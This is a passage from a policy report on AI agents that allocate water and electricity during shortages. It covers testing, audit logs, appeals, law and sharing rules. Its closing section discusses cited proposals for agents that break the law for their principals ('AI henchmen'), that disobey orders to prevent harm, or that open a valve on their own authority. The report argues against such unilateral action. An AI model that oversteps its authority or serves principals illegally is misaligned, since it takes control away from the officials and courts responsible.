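Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, 2022) used this method on OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing US tax returns. With help from tax experts, they wrote 16 rules about how the returns of similar taxpayers should compare. One rule concerned a tax credit for low- and moderate-income workers. In 2020, married couples who filed together could not receive the credit if their income exceeded $56,844, so claiming it should not have changed the result of their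 return.

The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed all 18,258 tests of that rule in an average 15-minute run. It also failed 16,381 of 19,936 tests of a rule that denied the credit to married people who filed separately. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test of both rules. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the method revealed a failure to update the software correctly for new legislation. An agency should therefore rerun all its tests after every update, including those for rules it did not intend to change.

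Comparing two cases at a time can miss an error that affects everyone. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues give the example of a program that taxes all income at 12 percent, although the law taxes the first $11,600 at 10 percent. Someone who earns $20,000 would owe $2,400 instead of $2,168. The program would still pass a test that checks only whether people with higher incomes owe more. To catch the error, the tester has to compare how fast the tax rises below and above $11,600.

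The same weakness affects water programs. A program that computes the correct seniority allocation and then halves everyone's share would pass every test in the table. Adding one unit of supply while users who can reach the water are still short would expose the error, because total deliveries should rise by one unit but would rise by only half a unit.

### Verifying a plan without rerunning it

When a solver finishes a linear program, it can also report a dual value for each limit. This is how much the best possible score would improve if the limit were loosened by one unit, as long as that change is small enough. An outsider can use these values to prove that a plan is optimal with only addition and multiplication.

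Suppose a river holds 10 units. A senior farm wants 8 and has a weight of 2, while junior homes want 6 and have a weight of 1. Minimising the weighted shortage is the same as maximising the score 2*a* + *h*, where *a* is the farm's water and *h* is the homes'. The solver gives the farm 8 units and the homes 2, for a score of 18. It also reports these dual values:

| Limit | Size | Dual value | Size × dual value |
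|---|---|---|---|
| River: *a* + *h* ≤ 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Farm's demand: *a* ≤ 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Homes' demand: *h* ≤ 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 18 |

The auditor multiplies each limit by its dual value and adds the results:

(*a* + *h*) + *a* ≤ 10 + 8, so 2*a* + *h* ≤ 18.

No plan that respects the limits can score more than 18, and the published plan scores 18, so it is optimal. The auditor can check this without using the agency's software or trusting whoever ran it. If the agency had given the farm 7 units and the homes 3, the plan would have scored 17, and no valid dual values could have proved it optimal.

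For a larger problem, write the program as

maximise *c* · *x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0,

where *x* lists the allocations, *c* the weights and *b* the sizes of the limits, and *A* is the table of coefficients in the limits. The auditor first checks that the plan itself respects the limits. A list of dual values *y* then proves the plan optimal if

*y* ≥ 0, *A*ᵀ*y* ≥ *c* and *b* · *y* = *c* · *x*.

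*A*ᵀ is the table *A* with its rows and columns swapped. Every linear program that has an optimal plan also has such a list, so an agency could publish one with each allocation. If it solves the problem one class at a time, it has to publish a list for each class.

These values prove only that the solver did what the programmer asked. In Israel and Lund's example where the senior's weight was too small, the solver could supply a valid proof for a plan that left the senior with nothing. An auditor still needs the inversion test to check the plan against the legal order. The proof is also valid for any of several tied plans, so it does not show that users of equal rank received equal shares.

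The method is less exact for switches that can only be on or off. In the earlier example of three 10 MW feeders, the utility had to cut 15 MW and could do so only by cutting 20. A linear program that allowed half-open feeders would prove that the utility had to cut at least 15 MW, but not that it had to cut the other 5.

### Certifying a spectrum access system

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the 3.5 GHz band, approves access systems in stages. The Wireless Innovation Forum, an industry body, worked with government agencies to write a test specification and publish test software. The federal Institute for Telecommunication Sciences ran the laboratory tests for the first group of systems.

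The test software simulated base stations, other access systems and official databases. It could register several stations, activate a protected radar zone, and check that the right stations received instructions to stop. It tested the limits on combined interference by calculating the expected result from a public reference model and comparing it with what the access system had allowed.

After passing, each system served real customers in a trial of at least 30 days, and its administrator reported the results to the FCC. The commission let five administrators begin trials in September 2019 and approved four for full commercial service in January 2020. It separately approves the sensor networks that detect radar. The rules also cover the data by requiring a trained installer to vouch for the location of many stations.

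A reference model is practical for radio spectrum because the rules state the interference limits as numbers. A water agency could similarly publish a set of invented rivers with allocations that its lawyers have approved. The set should include cases that are known to be easy to get wrong, such as a senior rights holder downstream of a junior one who returns most of the water, or an emergency regulation that expires overnight. The agency would have to revise the set whenever a court changed how a statute is interpreted.

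### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two welfare systems show how much damage a wrongly encoded rule can do. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The law based benefits on fortnightly income, but the government had only annual figures from the tax office. If recipients did not supply payslips or other evidence, the program divided the annual figure evenly among the year's fortnights.

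Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits. Averaging the annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would find undeclared income in all 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing.

A metamorphic test would have exposed the error. A person with steady earnings and a person who earned the same total in six months should have different entitlements, but averaging gave them the same one.

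Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, nobody published the rulings, and the program continued. Only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case, did the government concede that averaging could not prove a debt.

When he approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

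Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system flagged differences between workers' and employers' records, in some cases after spreading a worker's quarterly earnings across every week. It sent the worker a short questionnaire, often to an online account that the worker no longer checked. If the worker did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud, although the law required intent. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

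The agency later reviewed the findings and concluded that 85 percent of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement, for a total of about 44,000 false findings. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but an agency that relied on it alone would still have accused thousands of innocent people.

A water agency could easily repeat the averaging error, because many farmers report their use by month. If an agent divided a monthly total by 30, it could accuse a farmer of pumping during a two-week curtailment when the farmer had taken all the water before the curtailment began.

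### Checking the data and replaying a decision

An auditor can compare a random sample of the agent's records with the original permits and decrees. If 5 percent of all records were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the error rate is below 5 percent.

Errors in large water rights matter more than errors in small ones. On the Eel River, two of the 683 rights made up most of the demand, and a random sample of 60 would miss both about 83 percent of the time. The auditor should check the largest and most senior rights first, then sample the rest.

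The auditor also needs to be able to replay a decision, which means running it again from the stored inputs and getting the same result. For the invented creek with an irrigation district, a farm and a group of homes, the log entry for the farm's cut might look like this:

```
DECISION   15 August 2026, farm, cut from 30 units to 0
data       natural flow 40 units, gauge read at 06:00, provisional
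           demands: district 30, farm 30, homes 40 (4 certified)
           priority dates: district 1880, farm 1910, homes 1990
rules      basic_needs, fish_flow, date_order; version of each
reading    "natural flow" means flow before any diversion;
           agency legal opinion of 3 July 2026
program    software version, solver settings, rule for ties
result     district 16, farm 0, homes 4; dual values attached
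power      deputy director, emergency regulation, section 1
approval   official's name, 08:40, documents the official saw
notice     sent 09:00, delivery confirmed 09:05
```

The log has to preserve the data as they stood when the agent made each decision. Staff on the Scott River have twice had to correct readings from the Fort Jones gauge. An auditor would replay a decision with the original reading to check whether the program worked properly, then replay it with the corrected reading to see whether a user lost water because of the gauge error.

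If a language model only proposes entries for a fixed program to check, the log should store each entry, the passage it is based on and the model's version. The replay can start from those entries, so it does not depend on the model giving the same answer twice.

An agency that controls its own log could change it after a dispute begins. To guard against this, it can send an outside body a cryptographic hash of each day's log. The hash is a short code computed from the log, and any later edit would almost certainly produce a different code.

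The log also has to be kept until any dispute is resolved. Spectrum administrators must keep most records for 60 months, but the appeal over the State Water Board's 2015 curtailment notices was not decided until 2022.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

People who lose their supply need to know more than that a computer ranked them too low. Legal Planet recommends that the State Water Board tell users when and why they must curtail, and when and why they can start again. A useful notice would contain:

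- the amount of the cut and when it starts and ends
- the rule and the legal power behind it
- the facts used about the user, such as priority date and past demand
- the conditions that would restore supply
- any exceptions the user could claim
- how to correct the facts or appeal, by what date, and whether the cut applies in the meantime.

The agent can work out the conditions for restoring supply. On the invented creek, the fish need 20 units, the homes are guaranteed 4 and the district is entitled to 30. The agent could therefore state in the notice that the farm will receive water once the natural flow exceeds 54 units, and a full supply at 84. The farmer could compare those figures with the gauge and might spot an error.

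Appeals about facts should be quick, because a clerk can often correct a misread date and rerun the allocation in minutes. Appeals about the meaning of a rule take longer, but they can affect far more people. If a tribunal rejects the agency's reading, the agency should either appeal the ruling openly or use its logs to find and recompute every decision that relied on that reading. Robodebt continued for more than two years after Carney's first rulings partly because each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it.

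Failure to reply to a notice should not count as agreement. Many workers in Michigan never saw the questionnaire that led to the fraud finding. Before an agency treats a missing reply as evidence, it should record whether the notice arrived and, if it did not, try another way to reach the person.

### Checking that users complied

In 2022, the Shasta River users who defied the order shared one water right from 1912. They took more than half the river's flow for over a week, according to Green Nylen and colleagues. State Water Board staff went to the site and told them to turn off their pumps, but they refused. The Board had no authority to shut the pumps down itself, and the maximum fine was $4,000, or about $50 per user. The 2026 Scott River order warned of much larger fines.

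A violation that large is easy to see at a gauge. An auditor can find smaller ones by comparing measured flows with those expected under the plan. If everyone on the invented creek obeyed the August plan, 20 units would remain below the last diversion. If the gauge there read 12, an unauthorised pump could have taken the missing 8 units, but well pumping, seepage into the streambed or a bad estimate of natural flow could also explain the shortfall.

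Legal Planet notes that action against a particular user requires the most detailed analysis, because the regulator has to show that the user diverted water when none was available under their water right. Meters on individual pumps would make this much easier to show. A user's own certificate of compliance is weaker evidence than a meter reading, and the log should record the two separately.

### When the EU AI Act applies

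The EU AI Act (2024) places extra duties on high-risk systems, which Annex III says include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Older systems generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

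The Act covers only AI systems, so some allocating agents fall outside it. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a program that sorts rights by date. A learned controller or a language-model agent would count as AI. It is less clear whether optimisation programs count, although the 2026 amendment lists systems based on search and optimisation among its types of AI.

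The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify an operator's system as high-risk in this category only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity. They define water supply as drinking water and waste water, so a program that divides a river among farms would probably not be high-risk in this category.

It is harder to decide whether an allocator for a city or a power grid is a "safety component". Under the amended Act, a system qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for performance optimisation or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

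The draft guidelines, which the Commission published two months before the amendment, define a safety component more narrowly. They require a system to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, and exclude tools that merely optimise it. Under that definition, a program that mistakenly cut off a hospital's water would not be a safety component, because it would not damage any pipes. The amended Act supports the opposite conclusion, because the failure could endanger patients. The Act outranks the guidelines, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the narrower definition.

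The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* leave the boundary of the high-risk category uncertain. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. It does not count a system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though the Commission accepts that forecast errors could affect the grid's stability.

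An AI system that chooses which feeders to cut to prevent a grid collapse therefore probably qualifies. One that can cut off drinking water to homes or hospitals has a good chance of qualifying, especially if no independent safeguard would catch a mistake.

An operator could not avoid the duties just by having an official approve each cut. The Act exempts systems that only prepare for a decision, but the draft guidelines do not count a specific recommendation as preparation. A model that only extracts data from permits might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but it loses that exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a high-risk decision.

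High-risk systems must log events automatically and allow effective human oversight, and operators must keep the logs for at least six months. But Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, excludes critical infrastructure. A household or factory that lost its supply would have to seek an explanation or appeal under other laws.

### Duties in the United States

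The United States has no comparable federal statute for AI in utilities. Public bodies' main duty comes from the Constitution, which bars states and cities from taking property without due process. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a city utility had repeatedly cut off a family's service during a billing dispute. The Supreme Court held that the utility should have told its customers how to contest a bill and given them a chance to speak to someone with the power to correct it.

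That case concerned unpaid bills, and in a genuine emergency courts let officials act first and hold a hearing later. Still, a public agency cannot escape the duty by handing the decision to a program. The duty does not normally bind privately owned utilities, whose customers depend on the rules of state utility commissions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1974, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, that heavy state regulation alone did not make a private electricity company part of the state.

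Federal agencies have more specific duties. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, gave them until April 2026 to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. The memorandum covers the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the western states, but not the State Water Board, TCEQ or a city water department.

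## Should an agent enforce the legal order strictly when people rarely have?

An agent that applies seniority exactly could change who gets water without any change in the law. In 1999 Israel and Lund wrote that strict enforcement of prior appropriation was rare. More often, everyone on the river shared the shortage, including senior holders. Junior holders may have planted orchards expecting this to continue.

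The answer depends partly on whether regulators chose to be lenient. Green Nylen and colleagues report that California's State Water Board has curtailed rights only in certain watersheds and certain major droughts, with a different approach each time. They blame a lack of staff and money, the threat of lawsuits, and political resistance. On the Shasta River, conditions warranted curtailment from April 2021, but the Board did not adopt the regulation it needed until mid-August and issued its orders in early September. Junior users kept their water for those months because the Board was not ready to act, and nobody had decided that they should have it. An agent could have computed the cuts in April, but, like the Board, it could not have ordered them without the regulation.

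Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that legislators write most laws expecting only partial enforcement, so perfect enforcement may be undesirable even if it becomes possible. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives the example of European privacy law, where automated monitoring could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended.

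This objection is weaker for water rights than for, say, speed limits. A particular senior user may go short of water if a regulator ignores a junior user who keeps pumping, whereas usually nobody else loses anything if the police ignore a driver who is slightly over the limit.

### The case for strictness

One argument for strict enforcement is that water rights are property. Buyers pay more for an old right because it delivers water in dry years, so an agency that shares that water with junior users takes away what the buyer paid for. The best reply is that ownership has limits, such as compulsory purchase and California's reasonable-use rule, so the argument supports compensating the owner as well as delivering the water. But compensation can take years in court, and it is a poor substitute for water if an orchard has died by then.

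Strictness also makes planning easier. A farmer who knows that a 1990 water right will get no water in a drought can plant vegetables, which can be skipped for a year, instead of almond trees. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should follow, calls predictable and uniformly applied rules a precondition of large-scale cooperation. But a published rule for sharing water would be just as predictable as seniority, and sudden strictness would surprise people on a river where they have shared for decades. To reduce the surprise, an agency could run the agent for a season without issuing its orders and publish a list of who would have lost water.

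A third argument is that discretion invites favouritism. An official who can choose which junior users to spare can favour friends or large employers. *Position* treats freedom from selective enforcement as a quality to assess separately from whether a statute is just. However, a strict agent still depends on human choices, such as the size of the safety buffer and the test for a futile call. Those choices are easier to inspect than hundreds of separate decisions by officials, but a biased choice affects every user on the river.

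### The case against strictness

Strictly enforcing the legal order can leave valuable or essential uses without water. On the 60-unit river, seniority leaves the homes with nothing. A legal floor can protect drinking water, and trade can move some of the remaining water to more valuable uses. Suppose a unit is worth $100 to the farm and $500 to the homes. If the homes buy 10 units for $300 each, each side gains $2,000. Strict enforcement encourages such trades, because few people will pay for water they expect to get for free.

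But the price in a water trade reflects what people can afford as well as what they need, and a sale can hurt other users. If 30 percent of the farm's water returns to the river and the homes return none, moving 10 units to the homes takes 3 units from whoever relied on the return flow. The agent should let the homes take only the 7 units the farm would have consumed.

Another objection is that priority dates record who was allowed to claim water. For example, California's Alien Land Law of 1913 barred Asian immigrants from owning farmland if they were ineligible for citizenship. Settlers also took land and water from Native Americans, whose use was older than any permit.

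Seniority sometimes helps people whom settlers displaced. Since *Winters v. United States* in 1908, American courts have recognised that reservations hold water rights dating from their creation or earlier, which makes many of these rights older than those of neighbouring farms. But many tribes' rights still have no agreed quantity, so an agent cannot allocate water to them correctly. Sharing water in proportion to past use instead of by seniority would not help people who were kept from acquiring rights, because they have no past use to count. A legislature could recognise new rights or buy old ones for them, but an agent that changed the priority dates itself would be making law.

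Strict enforcement may also damage informal arrangements that keep the peace. Neighbours who share a ditch have to cooperate in wet years too, and a senior user may prefer losing some water to ruining a neighbour's crop. In Texas, senior users can make that choice by not making a priority call, so an agent should wait for a call before it cuts anyone's supply on their behalf. However, informal sharing can also put pressure on a senior user who cannot risk a quarrel. A written agreement lets people share by consent and gives the agent definite terms to apply.

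### The Russian River agreement

Under a 2022 agreement on the upper Russian River in California, senior water users could give up part of their water, and participating junior users could take it instead of being cut off. In July 2020, the State Water Board had invited local water managers to design their own response to the drought, and it curtailed users on the river in 2021. The Russian River Steering Committee, in its *2022 Upper Russian River Voluntary Water Sharing Program Implementation Report* (2023), describes weekly two-hour meetings and dozens of smaller ones before the Board approved the agreement on 7 June 2022.

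Senior users still faced smaller reductions than junior ones under the draft terms, according to Maven's Notebook's *A creative approach can help Russian River farmers* (2022). The programme could run only if enough participants still had water under their own rights to meet everyone's minimum needs. The upper river has hundreds of right holders. A Board engineer quoted in North Bay Business Journal's *State Water Board approves historic Russian River water sharing agreement* hoped they would all join, but thought as few as ten might be enough, depending on who they were.

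The programme lasted five weeks. The upper river depends partly on water that the Pacific Gas and Electric Company diverts from the Eel River, and that summer federal regulators approved a cut in the diversion from 75 cubic feet per second to 5. RRFC's *Upper Russian River Voluntary Water Sharing Program* reports that the diversion did not recover. The Board lifted the curtailments later in the year, after demand fell and rain came. The Steering Committee believes that if the company had applied earlier, the diversion would have stayed near 20 or 25 cubic feet per second and the programme could probably have continued.

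Junior users had water for four weeks longer than in 2021, and the committee credits the programme with saving crops. But supply and demand can differ between years, so this comparison does not isolate the programme's effect. The committee also designed the programme it was assessing, and lacked the information to measure its effects on farm output, the local economy or wildlife. According to the State Water Board's *Voluntary Water Sharing Program*, the committee is still exploring ways to use the idea again.

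The experience somewhat supports strict enforcement as a fallback. The Board offered the programme as an alternative to curtailment, and junior users would have had much less reason to join if they had expected to keep their water anyway.

The agreement also had to protect people who did not sign it. The State Water Board's *Upper Russian River 2022 Water Sharing Agreement* (2022) argues that participants share only water that would not otherwise have been available, so nobody outside the programme loses any. Suppose the 60-unit river falls to 40 units. Seniority gives the farm 30, the factory 10 and the homes nothing. If the farm then gives 6 units to the homes under an agreement the factory has not joined, the factory still gets 10. The factory loses nothing from this apparent priority inversion if the farm would otherwise have used those 6 units.

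But if the farm had planned to leave a field unplanted, the factory should have received the 6 units. So an agent should check that a senior user would have taken the water. It can then compute the strict allocation, keep every nonparticipant's share at that level, and redistribute only the participants' water.

### Three ways to share a shortage

People who agree to share still have to choose a formula. Economists call it a claims problem when the claims add up to more than the supply. Suppose a river has 60 units of water, and a village claims 10, a farm 30 and an irrigation district 60. The district has the oldest right and the village the newest.

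| Rule | Village | Farm | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Proportional | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Equal awards | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 15 | 45 |

Each sharing rule uses one number, λ, which the program sets so that the allocations add up to the supply:

- **Proportional:** each user gets λ × claim. Here λ is 0.6.
- **Equal awards:** each user gets λ, or the full claim if that is smaller. Here λ is 25.
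- **Equal losses:** each user gets the claim minus λ, or nothing if the claim is smaller than λ. Here λ is 15.

The equal awards rule protects the village without a separate guaranteed minimum. The equal losses rule leaves the village without water, as seniority does, so an agreement to share does not necessarily protect essential uses.

The rules also differ in how users can manipulate them. If the district raised its claim from 60 to 90, equal awards would still give it 25, the proportional rule would raise its share from 36 to about 42, and equal losses would give it all the water. Under equal awards, the district could gain by splitting into two users who each claim 30, since together they would get about 33. Under equal losses, the village and the farm could gain by merging, which would raise their combined share from 15 to 20. Splitting or merging doesn't change users' combined share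 under the proportional rule, so an agency that uses it still has to check the claims but doesn't have to investigate who owns which company.

### Rules for a whole river

None of these formulas depends on where water enters the river. *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) studies rules that do. In its model, countries lie along a river and each adds some water. Suppose four countries, from upstream to downstream, add 12, 4, 0 and 10 units.

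| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 12 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Full transfer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Geometric, keeping half | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Serial | 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 14.3 |

Under the no-transfer rule, each country keeps its own inflow. Full transfer sends all the water to the last country, reflecting the doctrine that upstream states may not alter the natural flow. A geometric rule is a compromise in which each country keeps a fixed fraction of the water that reaches it and passes on the rest. The serial rule divides each inflow equally between the country where it enters and every country downstream.

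Martínez and Moreno-Ternero show that the geometric rules, including versions in which each country keeps a different fraction, are the only ones with three properties. The first is that doubling every inflow doubles every share, and the second is that a change in one country's inflow does not affect anyone upstream. The third, partial-implementation invariance, is useful for a program that works its way down a river, because once the upstream users have received their shares, the program can apply the rule again to the remaining water without changing the shares downstream.

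They also calculated the fractions that would reproduce the current division of the Nile. If each country can have its own fraction, some set of fractions will reproduce any physically possible division of one year's water, so the match does not show that the current division is fair. The model also leaves out how much water each country needs and when it began using the river. The model could help people negotiate a new agreement, but an agent could not use it in place of a statute that ranks users by date.

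### Choosing what to optimise

An agency might instead ask the agent to minimise the total harm from a shortage, which requires comparing one user's harm with another's. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of objective depends on which comparisons are justified.

Suppose plan A gives the farm a benefit of 8 and the homes 2, while plan B gives the farm 5 and the homes 4. Each user's benefit is measured on its own scale from a common starting plan. Adding the benefits favours plan A, by 10 to 9. But if the homes' scale is multiplied by ten, plan B wins by 45 to 28, even though everyone's situation is the same. Multiplying the benefits avoids this problem, because plan B wins on both scales, by 20 to 16 on the old one and by 200 to 160 on the new one.

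Shilov and colleagues derive the following choices, given some basic conditions, such as preferring a plan that is better for everyone:

- If the agency can compare gains and losses between users, it can minimise a weighted sum of costs.
- If it can compare only who is worse off, it should minimise the largest cost.
- If it can't compare users at all, it can multiply each user's improvement over a fixed benchmark, although this requires relaxing one of the conditions.

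This result weakens the claim that an agent should send water to its most valuable use, because somebody first has to justify the comparison. Seniority needs only dates, quantities and the layout of the river, but it ignores harm. Shilov and colleagues' approach, by contrast, ranks plans only by their costs to users. A right's date could matter at most through a fixed weight, which would be ruled out if the agency had to treat all users alike. In a state that ranks rights by date, an agent could use this approach only for choices that the law leaves open.

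### Breaking the order to prevent grave harm

Suppose a town of 200 people loses its wells on a Saturday. A farm has the older right to the only nearby stream, the law guarantees no minimum supply, and the official who could issue an emergency order does not answer the phone. The town needs 11,000 gallons a day, which the farm would hardly miss. Should the agent open the valve?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to act illegally, even when the people they serve tell them to. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principals when they expect to get away with it. A henchman that allocates electricity might keep the power on for a governor's donors. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that in ordinary agency law, human agents remain responsible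 for their own violations, so employers can't use them to shift harm onto others without consequence.

The argument is strongest for government. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, and an AI agent does not fear prison or disgrace. Few participants at the 2025 workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The Institute for Law & AI adds that law has advantages over general moral principles as a guide for AI because democratic institutions make it, it comes from a limited set of recognised sources, and there are established ways to settle disputes about its meaning.

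Critics reply that perfect obedience can be harmful. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency. The law sometimes excuses a violation that prevents a greater harm, and some disobedience has been morally admirable. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-designed system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, but they warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law.

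Automation also makes it harder for people to disobey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum as writing that properly working machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". A ditch manager can refuse to close a gate when closing it would leave a family without water. If software controls the gate, there may be no one who can refuse.

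O'Keefe and colleagues do not require agents to obey every law perfectly. They leave open which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take, and they accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. For doubtful cases, they consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, without relying on bribery or hidden evidence to get a favourable ruling, but they acknowledge that many rules that bind governments never reach a court. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. If such agents allocated water, one mistaken ruling could redirect it on every river in a state overnight.

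*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues for agents that recognise when an order would lead to harm and intervene to prevent it. But it concedes that "harm" is not well defined for current systems and that outside laws and regulations should define it. In a shortage, almost every allocation harms somebody, so an instruction to prevent harm would do very little to determine who gets the resource.

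The agent should not take water from the farm on its own authority, even though the town's case is strong. It may not know that a water truck is on the way, and the same program would repeat any mistake on every river where an agency used it. Towns would also learn which emergency claims made it open a valve. In *TCEQ v. Texas Farm Bureau*, the court held that the agency could not exempt cities from a priority call, and software acting for an agency has no greater power. Unlike the agent, a human official who breaks the rule can plead necessity and answer for the decision in court.

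The agent also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to act. If it declines to cut off a junior user, that user may keep taking a senior user's water. On a power grid, refusing to disconnect any customers could cause a grid-wide blackout.

The agent should instead alert someone who can lawfully help. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three stages for reporting wrongdoing by the organisation behind a system. The agent reports first to internal compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator, though it may skip the internal stage in an urgent case. Someone checks each report against the evidence, and the reporter's identity is sealed to prevent retaliation.

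Their formal definition needs correcting before a programmer uses it. It protects reports to an auditor or regulator only in urgent cases, but the accompanying procedure also allows the agent to make such reports if the internal stage fails. An agent whose compliance office ignored a serious but less urgent problem would therefore lose protection when it reported the problem to an auditor or regulator.

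Similar escalation steps could help in the town's emergency, although the emergency is not wrongdoing and so reporting it would breach no secret. The agent could call the duty official, then a deputy, then the emergency services, who might bring water by truck without affecting anyone's water rights.

Lawmakers can also deal with such emergencies in advance. A statute could let the agent release up to 55 gallons per person for 48 hours if a town's supply fails and no official responds, and require the state to pay the farm. The release would then be lawful, and the agent could check the limits. For emergencies that no statute anticipates, the utility should keep a valve that an engineer can open by hand.
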